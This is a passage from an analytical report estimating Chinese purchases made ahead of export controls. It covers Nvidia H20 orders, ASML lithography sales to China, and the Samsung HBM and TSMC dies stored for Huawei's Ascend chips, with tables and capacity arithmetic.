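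In early April The Information reported that Chinese companies had placed at least $16 billion of H20 orders in the first three months of the year, ahead of a possible ban. Its sources were two people with direct knowledge of the transactions. Nvidia's total sales in China had been $17 billion in the previous fiscal year.

Nikkei Asia published a smaller figure after the ban. One person told it that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had asked for about one million H20s as soon as possible, ideally by the end of May. Another valued these rush orders at more than $12 billion and said Nvidia had shipped several billion dollars' worth in time. The implied price is about $12,000 a chip. The two order totals are compatible because Nikkei's covers three companies' request for fast delivery, while The Information's covers a whole quarter of orders from a wider group of buyers.

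Epoch AI's estimate of 220,000 H100-equivalents, or about 1.5 million H20s, implies a similar average price of just over $12,000 per chip. At that price, the $13.4 billion of earlier imports would have been about 1.1 million chips. This is consistent with Nikkei's description of the million chips requested in 2025 as roughly a full year's supply.

### Matching the orders to Nvidia's accounts

Nvidia's own figures account for about $15.1 billion of the $16 billion. The company sold $4.6 billion of H20s before the ban and could not ship another $2.5 billion in the same quarter. In May 2025, its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, told investors that it expected to lose about $8 billion of H20 sales in the following quarter.

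The match is approximate because some of the chips delivered in February may have filled orders from 2024, and the $8 billion forecast may include orders Nvidia had not yet received. Still, the total suggests that the reported orders covered roughly what Nvidia planned to ship to China over two quarters, and that less than a third of that amount arrived.

The table converts each dollar amount into chips at $12,000 each. Its rows overlap, so they can't be added together.

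| What the figure counts | Value | H20 chips, approximate | H100-equivalents, approximate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders placed from January to March 2025 (The Information) | At least $16 billion | 1.3 million | 200,000 |
| Rush orders by three companies (Nikkei Asia) | Over $12 billion | 1 million | 150,000 |
| Sales from late January to 9 April 2025 (Nvidia) | $4.6 billion | 380,000 | 57,000 |
| Shipments blocked in the same quarter (Nvidia) | $2.5 billion | 210,000 | 31,000 |
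| Expected sales lost in the next quarter (Nvidia) | About $8 billion | 670,000 | 100,000 |
| All imports from launch to ban (Epoch AI) | Almost $18 billion | 1.5 million | 220,000 |

The first and last rows measure different things. The $16 billion figure covers three months of orders, most of which Nvidia never filled, while the $18 billion figure covers everything that reached China over about a year. Adding them would count the chips delivered in early 2025 twice and include about $11 billion of chips that never arrived.

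Nvidia also wrote down H20 stock and components that it could no longer sell. In April it announced that it expected a charge of up to $5.5 billion, which it later reduced to $4.5 billion because it could reuse some materials. The charge reflects what the stock and components cost Nvidia, so it can't be compared directly with order values. Nvidia said it lost $10.5 billion in sales, about twice the first estimate of the charge, which is a plausible ratio of price to cost.

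The write-down suggests that the orders were serious, although customers who expected to receive only part of their orders could have inflated the $16 billion total. Kress linked the write-down to orders that Nvidia had received before 9 April. Nvidia had made chips and committed to buying components to fill those orders, and it probably would not have done so on this scale if it had expected customers to back out.

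The H20 is harder to trace in Nvidia's revenue from China, partly because the company has defined that revenue in two ways. Until late 2025 it assigned revenue to the place where the customer was billed. This method misses some purchases by Chinese companies, which can have bills sent to subsidiaries abroad. Nvidia then switched to the location of the customer's headquarters and recalculated earlier years. The new method captures Chinese companies' foreign purchases, but it also includes chips that a Chinese computer maker builds into machines for sale in other countries.

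| Nvidia revenue, billions of dollars | Billed to China | Customers headquartered in China | Customers headquartered in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year to January 2024 | About 10 | 12.3 | 31.5 |
| Year to January 2025 | About 17 | 25.0 | 77.5 |
| Quarter to April 2025 | 5.5 | 9.7 | 25.7 |
| Year to January 2026 | Not published | 19.7 | 149.6 |

In the quarter when the ban on H20 sales began, Nvidia's revenue billed to China was $5.5 billion, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier (Nvidia, 2025). It fell to $2.8 billion the next quarter (Fortune, 2025). Trade economists found a similar surge and drop among American importers, but here the ban caused the drop by stopping H20 sales, so the drop doesn't show that buyers had all they wanted.

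Nvidia's revenue from customers headquartered in China includes much besides the H20. H20 sales made up $4.6 billion of the $9.7 billion in the quarter to April 2025, leaving about $5 billion from other products. A year later, Nvidia shipped no Hopper chips to China but still earned $4.55 billion from customers headquartered there, according to Nvidia (2026). An accelerator count based on total revenue from China would therefore be too high under either definition.

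### A comparison with American buyers

In the year to January 2025, Nvidia's revenue from customers headquartered in China rose by 103%, while its revenue from American customers rose by 146%. The comparison is imperfect, because Chinese companies could legally import only weaker chips. Even so, by itself, the growth in Chinese purchases in 2024 needs no explanation beyond the worldwide boom.

Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20 chips before the ban in the quarter to April 2025. That was 37% more than the earlier average of about $3.4 billion a quarter, which comes from spreading $13.4 billion of H20 imports over four quarters. Revenue from American customers rose almost as much, to 33% above its average for the previous year, although no ban threatened those customers. The true growth in H20 sales was probably lower than 37%, because the chip was on sale for only part of 2024.

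The surge is much clearer in planned sales. If Nvidia had shipped the blocked $2.5 billion, H20 sales in the quarter would have reached $7.1 billion, more than twice the earlier average. Expected sales for the following quarter were even higher. Chinese companies were trying to increase their H20 purchases far faster than American companies were increasing their own purchases, but most of the extra chips had not been delivered when the ban came.

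By Epoch AI's estimates, all the H20s that China imported amount to about 1% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, and to about a third of the capacity of one American company, xAI. Even allowing for the H20's fast memory, which this measure ignores, the amount alone is weak evidence that Chinese companies were buying beyond any commercial need. Kress told investors that Nvidia expected the Chinese market for accelerators to grow to nearly $50 billion. Nvidia was arguing against the controls and had an interest in a high forecast, but orders of $16 billion for about half a year are consistent with a market of that size.

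### DeepSeek and the expected ban

In January 2025 the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American models at a much lower cost and that anyone could download and offer to customers. Chinese orders for the H20 went up, although investors had at first feared that efficient models would reduce demand for chips (Fortune, 2025). An efficient model needs less computing for each answer, but total computing rises if the lower price attracts enough new use. In February Tencent began integrating DeepSeek's model into WeChat, an app with more than a billion users.

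The kind of chip the companies ordered fits this explanation. At $12,000, an H20 costs about $80,000 per H100-equivalent of computing speed, compared with about $32,000 for an A800 in 2023. That is expensive for most training, which needs computing speed, but the H20's fast memory can justify the price for a company that has to answer millions of users. Buyers could not legally import a better Nvidia chip for training, so their choice is weaker evidence than it would be in an open market. Training also now overlaps more with inference, because developers train reasoning models partly by having them produce huge numbers of trial answers, and the H20 is well suited to that step.

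The timing of the orders does little to show whether DeepSeek or the expected ban drove them, because DeepSeek's R1 model and the first press reports of a possible H20 restriction both came out in January 2025. But sources told Nikkei Asia that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had begun preparing for such a restriction in 2024, before DeepSeek gave them a new use for the chips.

The requested delivery date also suggests that the threat of a ban influenced the orders. A company whose needs are growing would normally spread deliveries over the year instead of holding idle chips, but the three companies asked for about a year's supply within a few months. DeepSeek could explain this only if it had multiplied their needs. If they had been using 1.1 million H20s a year and their needs doubled, a million chips would last less than six months, and if their needs quadrupled, less than three. No company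 has published figures showing how fast its use grew. The most likely explanation is that DeepSeek increased the number of chips the companies wanted and the threat of a ban led them to seek quick delivery.

In the plainest account of the second rush, an executive at a leading Chinese technology company told Nikkei Asia that the ban had been no surprise and that every major Chinese technology company had stockpiled H20s in advance, since "it wasn’t banned at the time, and given its strong performance, why not?" This account comes from one unnamed person speaking after the ban, when a company had good reason to look well prepared. But it fits a buyer with a low h, such as a firm that is sure it can use the chips soon. Nothing in the remark suggests that the executive expected AI to transform the world, though a buyer who did expect that could have said the same thing.

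An executive at a company that supplies ByteDance and Alibaba's cloud business met both firms after the ban and described them as "very calm". Both told the supplier that their ambitious plans for new data centres that year were unchanged. Their stocks of H20s may partly explain this confidence, but they also had other options. Chinese companies were looking for ways to use Nvidia chips abroad, where both firms already had data centres, and Chinese data-centre operators were speeding up tests of Huawei's accelerators.

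Lee thought domestic chips or rented computing power could partly replace the H20 for small and medium-sized models. He was more worried about the H100s and H800s that Chinese companies had acquired earlier. Many large models still depended on them for training, and he expected the development of advanced models to suffer seriously if those stocks ran out.

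## ASML lithography sales to China in 2023 and 2024

A country that cannot import AI chips needs lithography machines to make its own. ASML's revenue from China rose from €2.9 billion in 2022 to €7.3 billion in 2023 and €10.2 billion in 2024. The increase could come from buying ahead of a feared ban, late delivery of old orders, or ordinary factory building, since the same machines also make chips for cars and washing machines.

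### Quarterly sales, in euros and as shares

ASML reports both system sales, which are sales of machines, and total sales, which also include servicing, spare parts and upgrades for machines that customers already own. It publishes China's share of system sales every quarter, based on where it ships the machines. The table shows that share multiplied by ASML's system sales.

| Quarter | ASML system sales, € billion | China's share | Sales to China, € billion |
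|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2023 | 5.3 | 8% | 0.4 |
| Q2 2023 | 5.6 | 24% | 1.3 |
| Q3 2023 | 5.3 | 46% | 2.4 |
| Q4 2023 | 5.7 | 39% | 2.2 |
| Q1 2024 | 4.0 | 49% | 1.9 |
| Q2 2024 | 4.8 | 49% | 2.3 |
| Q3 2024 | 5.9 | 47% | 2.8 |
| Q4 2024 | 7.1 | 27% | 1.9 |
| Q1 2025 | 5.7 | 27% | 1.5 |
| Q2 2025 | 5.6 | 27% | 1.5 |
| Q3 2025 | 5.6 | 42% | 2.3 |
| Q4 2025 | 7.6 | 36% | 2.7 |
| Q1 2026 | 6.3 | 19% | 1.2 |

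ASML's quarterly system sales to China add up to €6.4 billion for 2023 (29% of its system sales), €9.0 billion for 2024 (41%) and €8.1 billion for 2025 (33%). China's share of total sales in 2023 was lower, at 26.3%, because Chinese customers accounted for only about 15% of ASML's service and upgrade business.

Press reports often mix up these measures. The 19% for early 2026 is a share of system sales, as Takshashila Institution's *ASML’s Blowout Quarter Is a Geopolitical Signal* (2026) reports, but Caixin's *ASML’s China Sales Slump as Export Curbs Bite* (2026) gives it as a share of total sales. The 41% and 33% are shares of the machines' value, but Tom's Hardware describes them as shares of the number of machines.

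China's share of ASML's lithography sales rose from 39% in the last quarter of 2023 to 49% in the first quarter of 2024, which several outlets reported as a record. The share rose even though sales to China fell from €2.2 billion to €1.9 billion, according to Koc (2024), in *Dutch semiconductor giant ASML blames ‘transition year’ as high-end chip demand slumps*. Sales to all other customers fell much further, from about €3.5 billion to €2.0 billion, with particular weakness in Taiwan and the United States, the biggest markets for EUV machines. If these other customers had kept buying at the earlier rate, China's share would have been about 35%.

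Chinese customers bought €1.9 billion of machines in the fourth quarter of 2024, the same as in the first quarter, but this was only 27% of ASML's system sales because its other customers had started buying again.

EUV machines further distort China's share of ASML's system sales, since ASML can't sell them there. In the third quarter of 2023, they brought in €1.9 billion of the €5.3 billion of system sales, according to Insider Monkey's *ASML Holding N.V. (NASDAQ:ASML) Q3 2023 Earnings Call Transcript*. Chinese customers accounted for about 70% of the rest. Their share of non-EUV system sales was about half for all of 2023 and about two thirds in 2024.

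In October 2025, ASML (2025) warned that its Chinese sales would fall significantly in 2026 from the very strong levels of 2024 and 2025. Caixin's *ASML Warns Two-Year China Sales Surge Is Coming to an End* (2025) reports that its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said they would return to a "more reasonable" level. In January 2026, ASML expected total sales of €34 to €39 billion for the year, with about 20%, or €7 to €8 billion, coming from China. By October 2026, it expected total sales of €44 to €45 billion and still put China's share at around 20%, according to the *Q3 FY2026 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), which raised the implied Chinese sales to about €8.9 billion.

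China's share of ASML's total sales is set to fall from 36% in 2024 to about 20% in 2026, mostly because of the AI boom elsewhere. The value of sales to China is set to fall by only about 13% over the same period. ASML expects its EUV business to grow by more than 45% in 2026, and none of that growth can come from China.

### Restrictions by machine model

The Dutch and American restrictions applied mainly to immersion machines, the more capable kind of DUV machine. These have a thin film of water between the lens and the wafer, which lets them print finer lines. The names of ASML's immersion models begin with NXT.

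The restricted models differ from the others mostly in overlay, the error in lining up one exposure with the previous one. The Dutch rule covered immersion machines with an overlay of 1.5 nanometres or less, and the American rule of October 2023 extended this to 2.4 nanometres for certain factories. The United States could regulate Dutch machines because they contained American parts.

| Machine | Restriction on sales to China | Effect |
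|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | Dutch licence, never granted for China | No sales |
| NXT:2000i, 2050i and 2100i | Dutch licence from 1 September 2023 | Sales under existing licences until the end of 2023 |
| NXT:1970i and 1980i | American licence for certain advanced factories from November 2023; Dutch licence from September 2024 | Sales to other factories continued |
| Older and simpler DUV machines | No general licence requirement | Sales continued |

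The period for using the existing licences ended early for some buyers. On 1 January 2024, ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024) disclosed that the Dutch government had recently withdrawn part of a licence for 2023 shipments of the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i. ASML said this affected a small number of customers in China. Because the promised grace period had not guaranteed delivery for those customers, others had a reason to take delivery early in future.

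The American rule required a licence to import an NXT:1970i or 1980i only if the buyer's factory was capable of making advanced chips. A factory making chips for household appliances could import an NXT:1980i without one. In its *Statement regarding US government's export control regulations announcement*, ASML said it expected the rule to apply to a limited number of Chinese factories. The later Dutch requirement did not end the trade. In October 2025, heise online's *Lithography systems* still listed the NXT:1980Di, a version of the 1980i, among the machines that ASML could sell to China.

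ASML estimated in early 2024 that the new restrictions would affect 10 to 15% of its sales to China. Based on its 2023 sales there of €7.3 billion, that is roughly €0.7 to €1.1 billion, or between 10 and 15 machines at an assumed price of €75 million each.

The estimate limits how much of the 2023 increase could have come from buyers stockpiling machines before they were restricted. ASML's Chinese revenue grew by about €4.3 billion that year. If restricted machines made up 15% of 2023 sales to China, and ASML had sold none of them there in 2022, they would explain about a quarter of the growth. The rest would have come from machines and services that the rules still allowed.

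Later sales support ASML's estimate, although the company had a reason to keep it low, since a large number would have worried shareholders. If the restrictions had covered much of what Chinese factories wanted, sales should have dropped in 2024, but they rose by €2.9 billion. The estimate is less informative about hedging in general, because a buyer that expected the next rule to be wider would also have bought permitted machines early. That expectation proved correct for the 1980i, which came under the Dutch licence rule eight months after the first deadline.

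### Buying before the deadline

In the Centre for European Reform's *China’s soaring Dutch imports signal stockpiling of ASML kit*, Sander Tordoir, an economist at the think tank, attributed the surge in Chinese imports from the Netherlands to a buying spree for ASML machines "before the drawbridge gets pulled up". He pointed out that each machine costs tens of millions of euros, so a few dozen can shift a country's trade statistics.

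The monthly figures fit his account. Chinese customs recorded about $1.1 billion of lithography imports from the Netherlands in December 2023, the last month before the restrictions took full effect. That was close to half of ASML's sales to China that quarter, although a machine's import and the revenue from it can be recorded in different months. The December figure was also about ten times that of a year earlier, but this comparison exaggerates the rush because ASML was selling very little to China around the start of 2023, only €0.4 billion in the first quarter.

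Tordoir has good evidence of which goods caused the surge, but weaker evidence of why buyers wanted them then. Press reports of a coming Dutch rule began in January 2023, and ASML normally takes a year or more to deliver an immersion machine after receiving an order. A factory that ordered in response to those reports would have struggled to get its machine by the third quarter, when sales to China had already reached €2.4 billion. A worried customer could instead press ASML to deliver an existing order sooner, or accept a machine before its building was ready.

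ASML's sales to China barely dipped after the deadline, although a rush to buy early should be followed by a drop, as it was among American importers who feared a tariff rise. Chinese customers bought €1.9 billion of machines in the first quarter of 2024, €2.3 billion in the second and €2.8 billion in the third. The third-quarter total, nine months after the deadline, was the largest in the series.

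One possible reason is that another deadline was approaching. The Dutch government began requiring its own export licences for the 1970i and 1980i in September 2024, and the US government was preparing the equipment controls it announced that December. Sales fell by almost a third in the fourth quarter, to €1.9 billion. The fall is consistent with buyers having rushed again to beat the controls, but this explanation requires a separate rush for each peak, and sales were back at €2.7 billion by late 2025.

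### The backlog of older orders

ASML attributed the surge to orders it had received long before. During the worldwide chip shortage of 2021 and 2022, it could not build enough machines to meet demand, and it filled less than half of its Chinese customers' orders. At the end of 2022, its unfilled orders from all customers totaled about €40 billion, nearly twice that year's sales. When chipmakers elsewhere postponed deliveries in 2023 because of a downturn, ASML shipped the machines to China.

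Suppose Chinese factories order 40 machines every year, but ASML delivers only 20 in each of the first two years, leaving a backlog of 40. If ASML finds spare capacity in the third year and delivers everything, it ships 80 machines. Its sales quadruple from the year before, even though orders stayed the same.

Delivery postponements by other customers explain the timing of ASML's 2023 sales to China better than the Dutch export deadline does. Sales to China rose in the same quarters as the postponements, and most of the machines that arrived had been ordered before the first reports of a Dutch rule. The postponements also explain how ASML could increase deliveries to China so quickly without building new production capacity.

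Chinese customers bought €8.1 billion of machines from ASML in 2025, only 10% less than in 2024. ASML had expected sales to China to fall back to their ordinary rate that year, once it had delivered the backlog of old orders. It acknowledged in its annual report that its DUV business in China had been stronger than it anticipated, so new orders must have replaced much of the backlog.

An order placed in 2022 and filled by ASML a year later may still have been a hedge against export controls, so the date of an order does not establish the motive for it. Chinese chipmakers had good reason to worry well before 2023. The United States had restricted sales to Huawei in 2019 and to SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, in 2020, and by the summer of 2022 newspapers were reporting that it wanted the Dutch government to stop sales of DUV machines.

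### Factories for mature-node chips

The simplest explanation for the purchases of machines that were never restricted is that Chinese companies were equipping new factories. China imports a large share of the chips used in its cars and appliances, and its government has tried for years to reduce this dependence. Tom's Hardware links the record purchases to the industrial plan Made in China 2025 and to factories that use older processes.

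In October 2025 a group of American lawmakers claimed that Chinese companies were clearly buying more tools than the country needed, to get ahead of further controls. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, rejected the idea of stockpiling the same month. According to Sterling and Vifflin, he argued that the machines ASML ships "are actually in a chips factory". ASML is in a position to know, because its own engineers install and service most of them.

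Dassen and the lawmakers could both be right. Dassen ruled out machines sitting in crates, while the lawmakers were concerned with capacity. A company can build a factory before its customers need it because it fears it won't be able to buy the equipment later. All its machines would then be installed, but the purchase would still be a hedge. Dassen's evidence would rule this out only if it included how busy the machines were.

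Demand for mature-node chips does not seem to fully explain Chinese buying. ASML said that in 2025 its mature-node business remained weak outside China, while Chinese customers bought more than expected. A global shortage of these chips would have led factories everywhere to expand. The difference suggests that Chinese companies were replacing imports, preparing for controls or following government policy. These motives are hard to separate because a government that fears controls will subsidise the replacement of imports.

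ASML projected that 5 to 10% of the world's chipmaking capacity in 2030 will exist for geopolitical reasons rather than because of market demand, according to the Takshashila Institution. The projection covers American, European and Japanese factories as well as Chinese ones. Any of these governments could want a domestic supply of chips without believing in transformative AI.

The backlog best explains the jump in sales in 2023, and factory building best explains why sales stayed high through 2025. The deadline probably moved some deliveries into the last months of 2023 and added perhaps €1 billion in sales of machines that buyers could not have obtained later. Fear of wider controls may have increased all these purchases, but ASML's figures can't show by how much.

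### Sales by other equipment makers

A chip factory also needs machines that deposit thin layers of material, etch patterns into them and inspect the result. If Chinese companies had been stockpiling only the tools that the Dutch rule was going to restrict, sales of this other equipment would have stayed flat.

In October 2025, the US House Select Committee on China published an investigation of the five largest chip toolmakers: ASML, the American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, and Japan's Tokyo Electron. It found that Chinese customers spent $38 billion with them in 2024, 66% more than in 2022 and 39% of the companies' combined sales. Most of this trade was legal. The committee concluded that the toolmakers were strengthening China's chip industry and supporting its military, and it asked for tighter controls, The Edge Singapore reported.

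ASML's sales to China grew much faster than those of the other four companies in the committee's total. That total rose 66% to $38 billion, which implies about $23 billion in 2022. ASML's revenue from China, converted to dollars, more than tripled from about $3 billion in 2022 to $11 billion in 2024, accounting for about half of the total increase. The other four companies' Chinese sales therefore grew from about $20 billion to $27 billion, or by roughly 36%.

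The 36% growth roughly measures how much faster Chinese companies were equipping factories, whatever their reasons. One explanation for ASML's additional growth is its backlog, since its Chinese sales in 2022 were unusually low compared with what customers had ordered. Another is that lithography machines were the riskiest equipment to run short of, because Chinese suppliers could already replace some foreign machines for etching and deposition but had no immersion lithography machine to offer.

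China still has very few domestically made immersion lithography machines. It plans to make five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, according to a report by The Information carried by Euronext, while ASML shipped 131 in 2025. In 2023, a Chinese factory had no substitute for an ASML machine and would have lost a great deal if a ban had come before it bought one, so even a company with purely commercial plans should have bought lithography machines first.

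### DUV machines and the production of AI chips

The finest line that a lithography machine can print in one exposure is approximately

line width = k × wavelength / NA

where NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens can gather, and k depends on how well the factory controls the process. An immersion DUV machine uses light of 193 nanometres and has an NA of 1.35. With a k of 0.28, close to the practical limit, the result is 40 nanometres. The densest layers of a 7-nanometre chip (the name is a marketing label) need lines about half as wide.

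A factory can print lines closer together than a single exposure allows by printing every second line in one exposure and the lines between them in another. The accuracy with which the exposures line up is called overlay. If the lines should be 20 nanometres apart and the second exposure lands 2 nanometres off, the gaps become 18 nanometres on one side and 22 on the other. Errors of this size build up over dozens of layers and ruin a growing share of the chips. The Dutch government chose the NXT:2000i and its successors for its rule because they reduce this error. An NXT:1980i can do the same work, but with more defects.

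The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC used only DUV machines for its first 7-nanometre process, on which it made Nvidia's A100, and SMIC makes Huawei's accelerators in a similar way. Much of the equipment that ASML sold to China in 2023 and 2024 could therefore have helped to produce AI chips, including machines sold for other purposes. A factory could buy an NXT:1980i for appliance chips and later move it to an advanced production line. Tom's Hardware also mentions reports that Chinese companies have been upgrading older DUV machines through unofficial channels.

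Making accelerators takes few of these machines, however. A wafer holds around 60 dies the size of the H100's. If 40% of them work, each wafer yields 24 usable dies, and a Chinese factory would need about 42,000 wafers to make one million a year. If each wafer passes through an immersion machine 40 times, the factory would need about 1.7 million passes. A machine that averages 150 wafers an hour over the whole year, about half of its rated speed, completes 1.3 million passes, so the work would occupy between one and two machines.

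A real production line needs more machines, because it keeps particular machines for particular layers and must have spares. If it needed five times as many, it would use six or seven, costing about €0.5 billion at €75 million each. Chinese customers spent about €15.4 billion on ASML systems in 2023 and 2024, so the machines needed to make one million accelerator dies a year would account for about 3% of that spending, and those needed for three million would account for about 10%.

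These numbers are rough and leave out the machines needed to make memory for the accelerators. A lower yield would raise them proportionally. They are still of the same order as ASML's estimate that the restrictions affected 10 to 15% of its Chinese sales, not all of which were for AI, because the same advanced factories also make phone processors. AI chips plausibly account for between 3 and 10% of ASML's Chinese sales. A determined national programme to make accelerators could account for so small a share without being visible in ASML's sales, and the rise from €2.9 billion to €10.2 billion would look much the same if no such programme existed.

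## High-bandwidth memory and chip dies stored before December 2024

A country with lithography machines still needs years of work before it can produce accelerators. Huawei, China's largest designer of AI chips, shortened the wait by storing foreign parts for its Ascend accelerators. Most of the memory came from Samsung, and many of the dies came from TSMC, although US rules had cut Huawei off from TSMC's advanced production in 2020.

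### Memory purchases from Samsung

Yang, Potkin and Freifeld reported for Reuters in August 2024 (*Chinese firms stockpile high-end Samsung chips as they await new US curbs*) that Huawei, Baidu and several start-ups were stockpiling Samsung's HBM because they expected US limits on it. One of their three sources said the companies had been buying more since early that year, months before the press first reported that a control was likely. The same source said this helped China account for about 30% of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of 2024.

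Most of the demand was for HBM2E, a version two generations behind the newest, which Huawei used in its Ascend chips. Other buyers included Tencent, satellite manufacturers, and Haawking, a chip design start-up. The satellite manufacturers were unlikely to be training large language models, so part of the rush probably had little to do with expectations about AI.

Chinese buyers also had few other suppliers to choose from. Only three companies make HBM in volume. Micron had stopped selling it to China in 2023, and SK Hynix had sold all its output for 2024 and almost all of it for 2025. Samsung still had memory to sell because it had struggled to qualify as a supplier to Nvidia. A company that depends on a single foreign supplier for an essential part has reason to hold a large stock even if it expects no export controls.

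The December 2024 rule covered the HBM2E memory these companies were buying. *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024), by the law firm Covington, gives the threshold as HBM2, one version earlier. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) says the rule applied only to memory more advanced than HBM2E, which would have left Huawei free to keep buying HBM2E and given it no reason to hurry.

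### How many stacks arrived, and when

The main estimates come from SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, April 2025) put the stock at 13 million HBM stacks and named Samsung as the largest supplier. In the firm's September report, Patel and colleagues estimated that Samsung had directly supplied 11.4 million of the 13 million stacks, and that the rest came through other suppliers and routes.

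Other analysts have mostly reused this number, so their agreement with it adds little evidence. Epoch AI's model of Huawei's output starts from 13 million stacks. Grunewald and Akula (2026), in *High-Bandwidth Memory*, write that Chinese firms bought 6 million stacks from Samsung before the control was announced and 7 million afterwards, also a total of 13 million. They appear to include in Samsung's total the 1.6 million stacks that SemiAnalysis attributed to other sources.

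The claim that 7 million stacks moved in a single month is less certain. Patel and colleagues first place these deliveries in the "1-month gap" between the announcement on 2 December and the compliance date of 31 December. But in the next paragraph they write that Samsung exported as much as it could "in that one quarter", which began two months before the announcement.

Samsung's accounts allow a rough check. The company said its HBM revenue in the last quarter of 2024 was 1.9 times that of the previous quarter, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung earnings sink amid slow transition to AI chips* (2025). If China still accounted for 30% of this revenue in the third quarter, and all the growth in the fourth came from China, Samsung's Chinese HBM sales would have quadrupled, from 30% to 120% of its total third-quarter HBM revenue.

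If the 7 million stacks arrived over the whole last quarter of 2024, Samsung had supplied the other 4.4 million earlier. Spread evenly over the first nine months of the year, that is about 1.5 million a quarter, so last-quarter deliveries were nearly five times the earlier rate. If all 7 million arrived in December and the other 4.4 million were spread evenly over the previous eleven months, last-quarter deliveries would have been about 7.8 million, or six and a half times third-quarter deliveries. The revenue figures fit the first scenario better, but the second is still possible because prices may have changed and Samsung's other customers may have bought less while they waited for its improved HBM3E.

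Manufacturing time is also evidence against a pure December rush. Memory makers need months to turn a blank wafer into finished stacks, so Samsung could have delivered 7 million stacks in four weeks only from stock or from production begun before the announcement. A cautious reading is that about 7 million stacks reached China in the last quarter of 2024, an unknown share of them after 2 December.

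The US government gave buyers plenty of time to stockpile. In August 2024 it was expected to announce the control that month, but it did not do so until December. Grunewald and Akula count nine months of official signals that the control was coming. In *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, Gregory Allen of the Washington think tank CSIS compares the process to a government that debates a surprise attack and settles on "attacking without the surprise".

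Samsung expected weak HBM sales in the first quarter of 2025, partly because of the export controls and partly because customers were waiting for the improved memory. As with the H20, the ban stopped sales, so a drop in sales doesn't show that buyers had enough HBM.

### The dies from TSMC

Huawei obtained its TSMC dies through Sophgo, a Chinese company that ordered them from TSMC. Patel and colleagues estimated in April 2025 that Huawei received 2.9 million dies this way, cut from about $500 million worth of wafers, or about $170 per die.

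Two other counts are compatible with theirs. Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, estimated that TSMC made nearly 3 million chips that matched Sophgo's design and probably ended up with Huawei, according to the South China Morning Post's *TSMC could face US$1 billion fine*. Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million and that Huawei had all of them. The possible fine supports the cost estimate. The rules cap the penalty at twice the value of the transactions, so a penalty of $1 billion or more implies transactions of at least $500 million.

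The HBM and die purchases are evidence of different expectations among the buyers. Chinese companies could buy HBM legally until the end of 2024, so they had a deadline. Huawei was already under a ban when TSMC made its dies, and it risked TSMC or the US government discovering where the dies were going. It therefore had reason to take as many as it could while the supply lasted. TSMC says it has not produced or sold these chips since October 2024.

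### From parts to accelerators

The Ascend 910B uses one of these dies and 64 gigabytes of memory, and the 910C uses two dies and 128 gigabytes. A stack of the stored HBM2E holds 16 gigabytes, so a 910B needs four stacks and a 910C needs eight, or four per die.

Some chips fail when Huawei's suppliers join the dies and the memory. Industry sources told CSIS that about 75% of 910Cs survived this step. Other Chinese companies also bought some of the stored memory. In *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026), Epoch AI assumes that Huawei received 80% of the 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million. The table shows how many 910Cs each stock could supply if Huawei made nothing else.

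| Stock | Amount | 910Cs with no losses | 910Cs if 75% survive packaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC dies, from officials cited by CSIS | Over 2 million | 1 million | 750,000 |
| TSMC dies, from Patel and colleagues | 2.9 million | 1.45 million | 1.09 million |
| HBM supplied directly by Samsung | 11.4 million stacks | 1.43 million | 1.07 million |
| All stored HBM | 13 million stacks | 1.63 million | 1.22 million |
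| Huawei's share of the HBM, from Epoch AI | 10.4 million stacks | 1.3 million | 975,000 |

The stocks of memory and dies match closely. At four stacks per die, 2.9 million dies need 11.6 million stacks, which lies between Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's share and the Chinese total. Huawei seems to have bought roughly as much memory as its TSMC dies required. This suggests that it was buying to match its dies rather than buying as much as it could, although Samsung's capacity may have set the limit instead.

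These parts could provide more rated computing speed than all the H20s China imported. Patel and colleagues give the speed of Huawei's CloudMatrix system, which links 384 910Cs. Dividing that speed by 384 puts each chip at about 0.79 of an H100. This comparison uses 16-bit speeds because the 910C does not natively support the 8-bit floating-point format behind the H100's rating. Between 975,000 and 1.09 million working 910Cs would therefore equal roughly 800,000 H100-equivalents, compared with about 220,000 for the H20s.

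The parts were also cheap. Epoch AI assumes a price of $15 per gigabyte for smuggled HBM, or $240 per stack, and Grunewald and Akula value 7 million stacks at over $1 billion, or at least $143 each. At those prices, all 13 million stacks cost about $2 billion to $3 billion, and the dies cost another $500 million. By comparison, China spent almost $18 billion on H20s. This comparison understates the 910C's cost because it leaves out packaging, boards and research. DeepSeek reportedly found that a 910C gave about 60% of an H100's performance when running a trained model and was unattractive for training.

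### Which part runs out first

Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend units in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025. Most of the 2024 units were 910Bs, and 653,000 of the 2025 units were 910Cs. The finished chips from both years contain between 2.0 and 2.2 million dies and between 7.9 and 8.9 million memory stacks, depending on how many 910Cs Huawei made in 2024. If a quarter of packages failed, Huawei used between 2.6 and 3.0 million dies and between 10.5 and 11.8 million stacks.

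By this arithmetic, two years of production would use up either stock. But Huawei can replace the dies with new ones from SMIC. CSIS estimates that a wafer holds about 80 Ascend dies, and its sources said 20% of the dies SMIC made were fully functional, or 16 per wafer. SMIC expected to process 50,000 wafers a month with its 7-nanometre technology by the end of 2025. If it used a tenth of that capacity for Ascend chips, it would make about 960,000 good dies a year, enough for 480,000 910Cs before packaging losses. The Financial Times reported a yield of 40%, which would double both figures.

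Those 480,000 accelerators would need 3.8 million stacks of memory. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT, China's largest maker of working memory for computers and phones, to produce only about 2 million stacks in 2026. They therefore concluded that Huawei would run out of memory before dies, and expected the shortage to limit its production by the end of 2025. They forecast that Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 with enough memory for all the dies, but only about 300,000 with the supply they expected.

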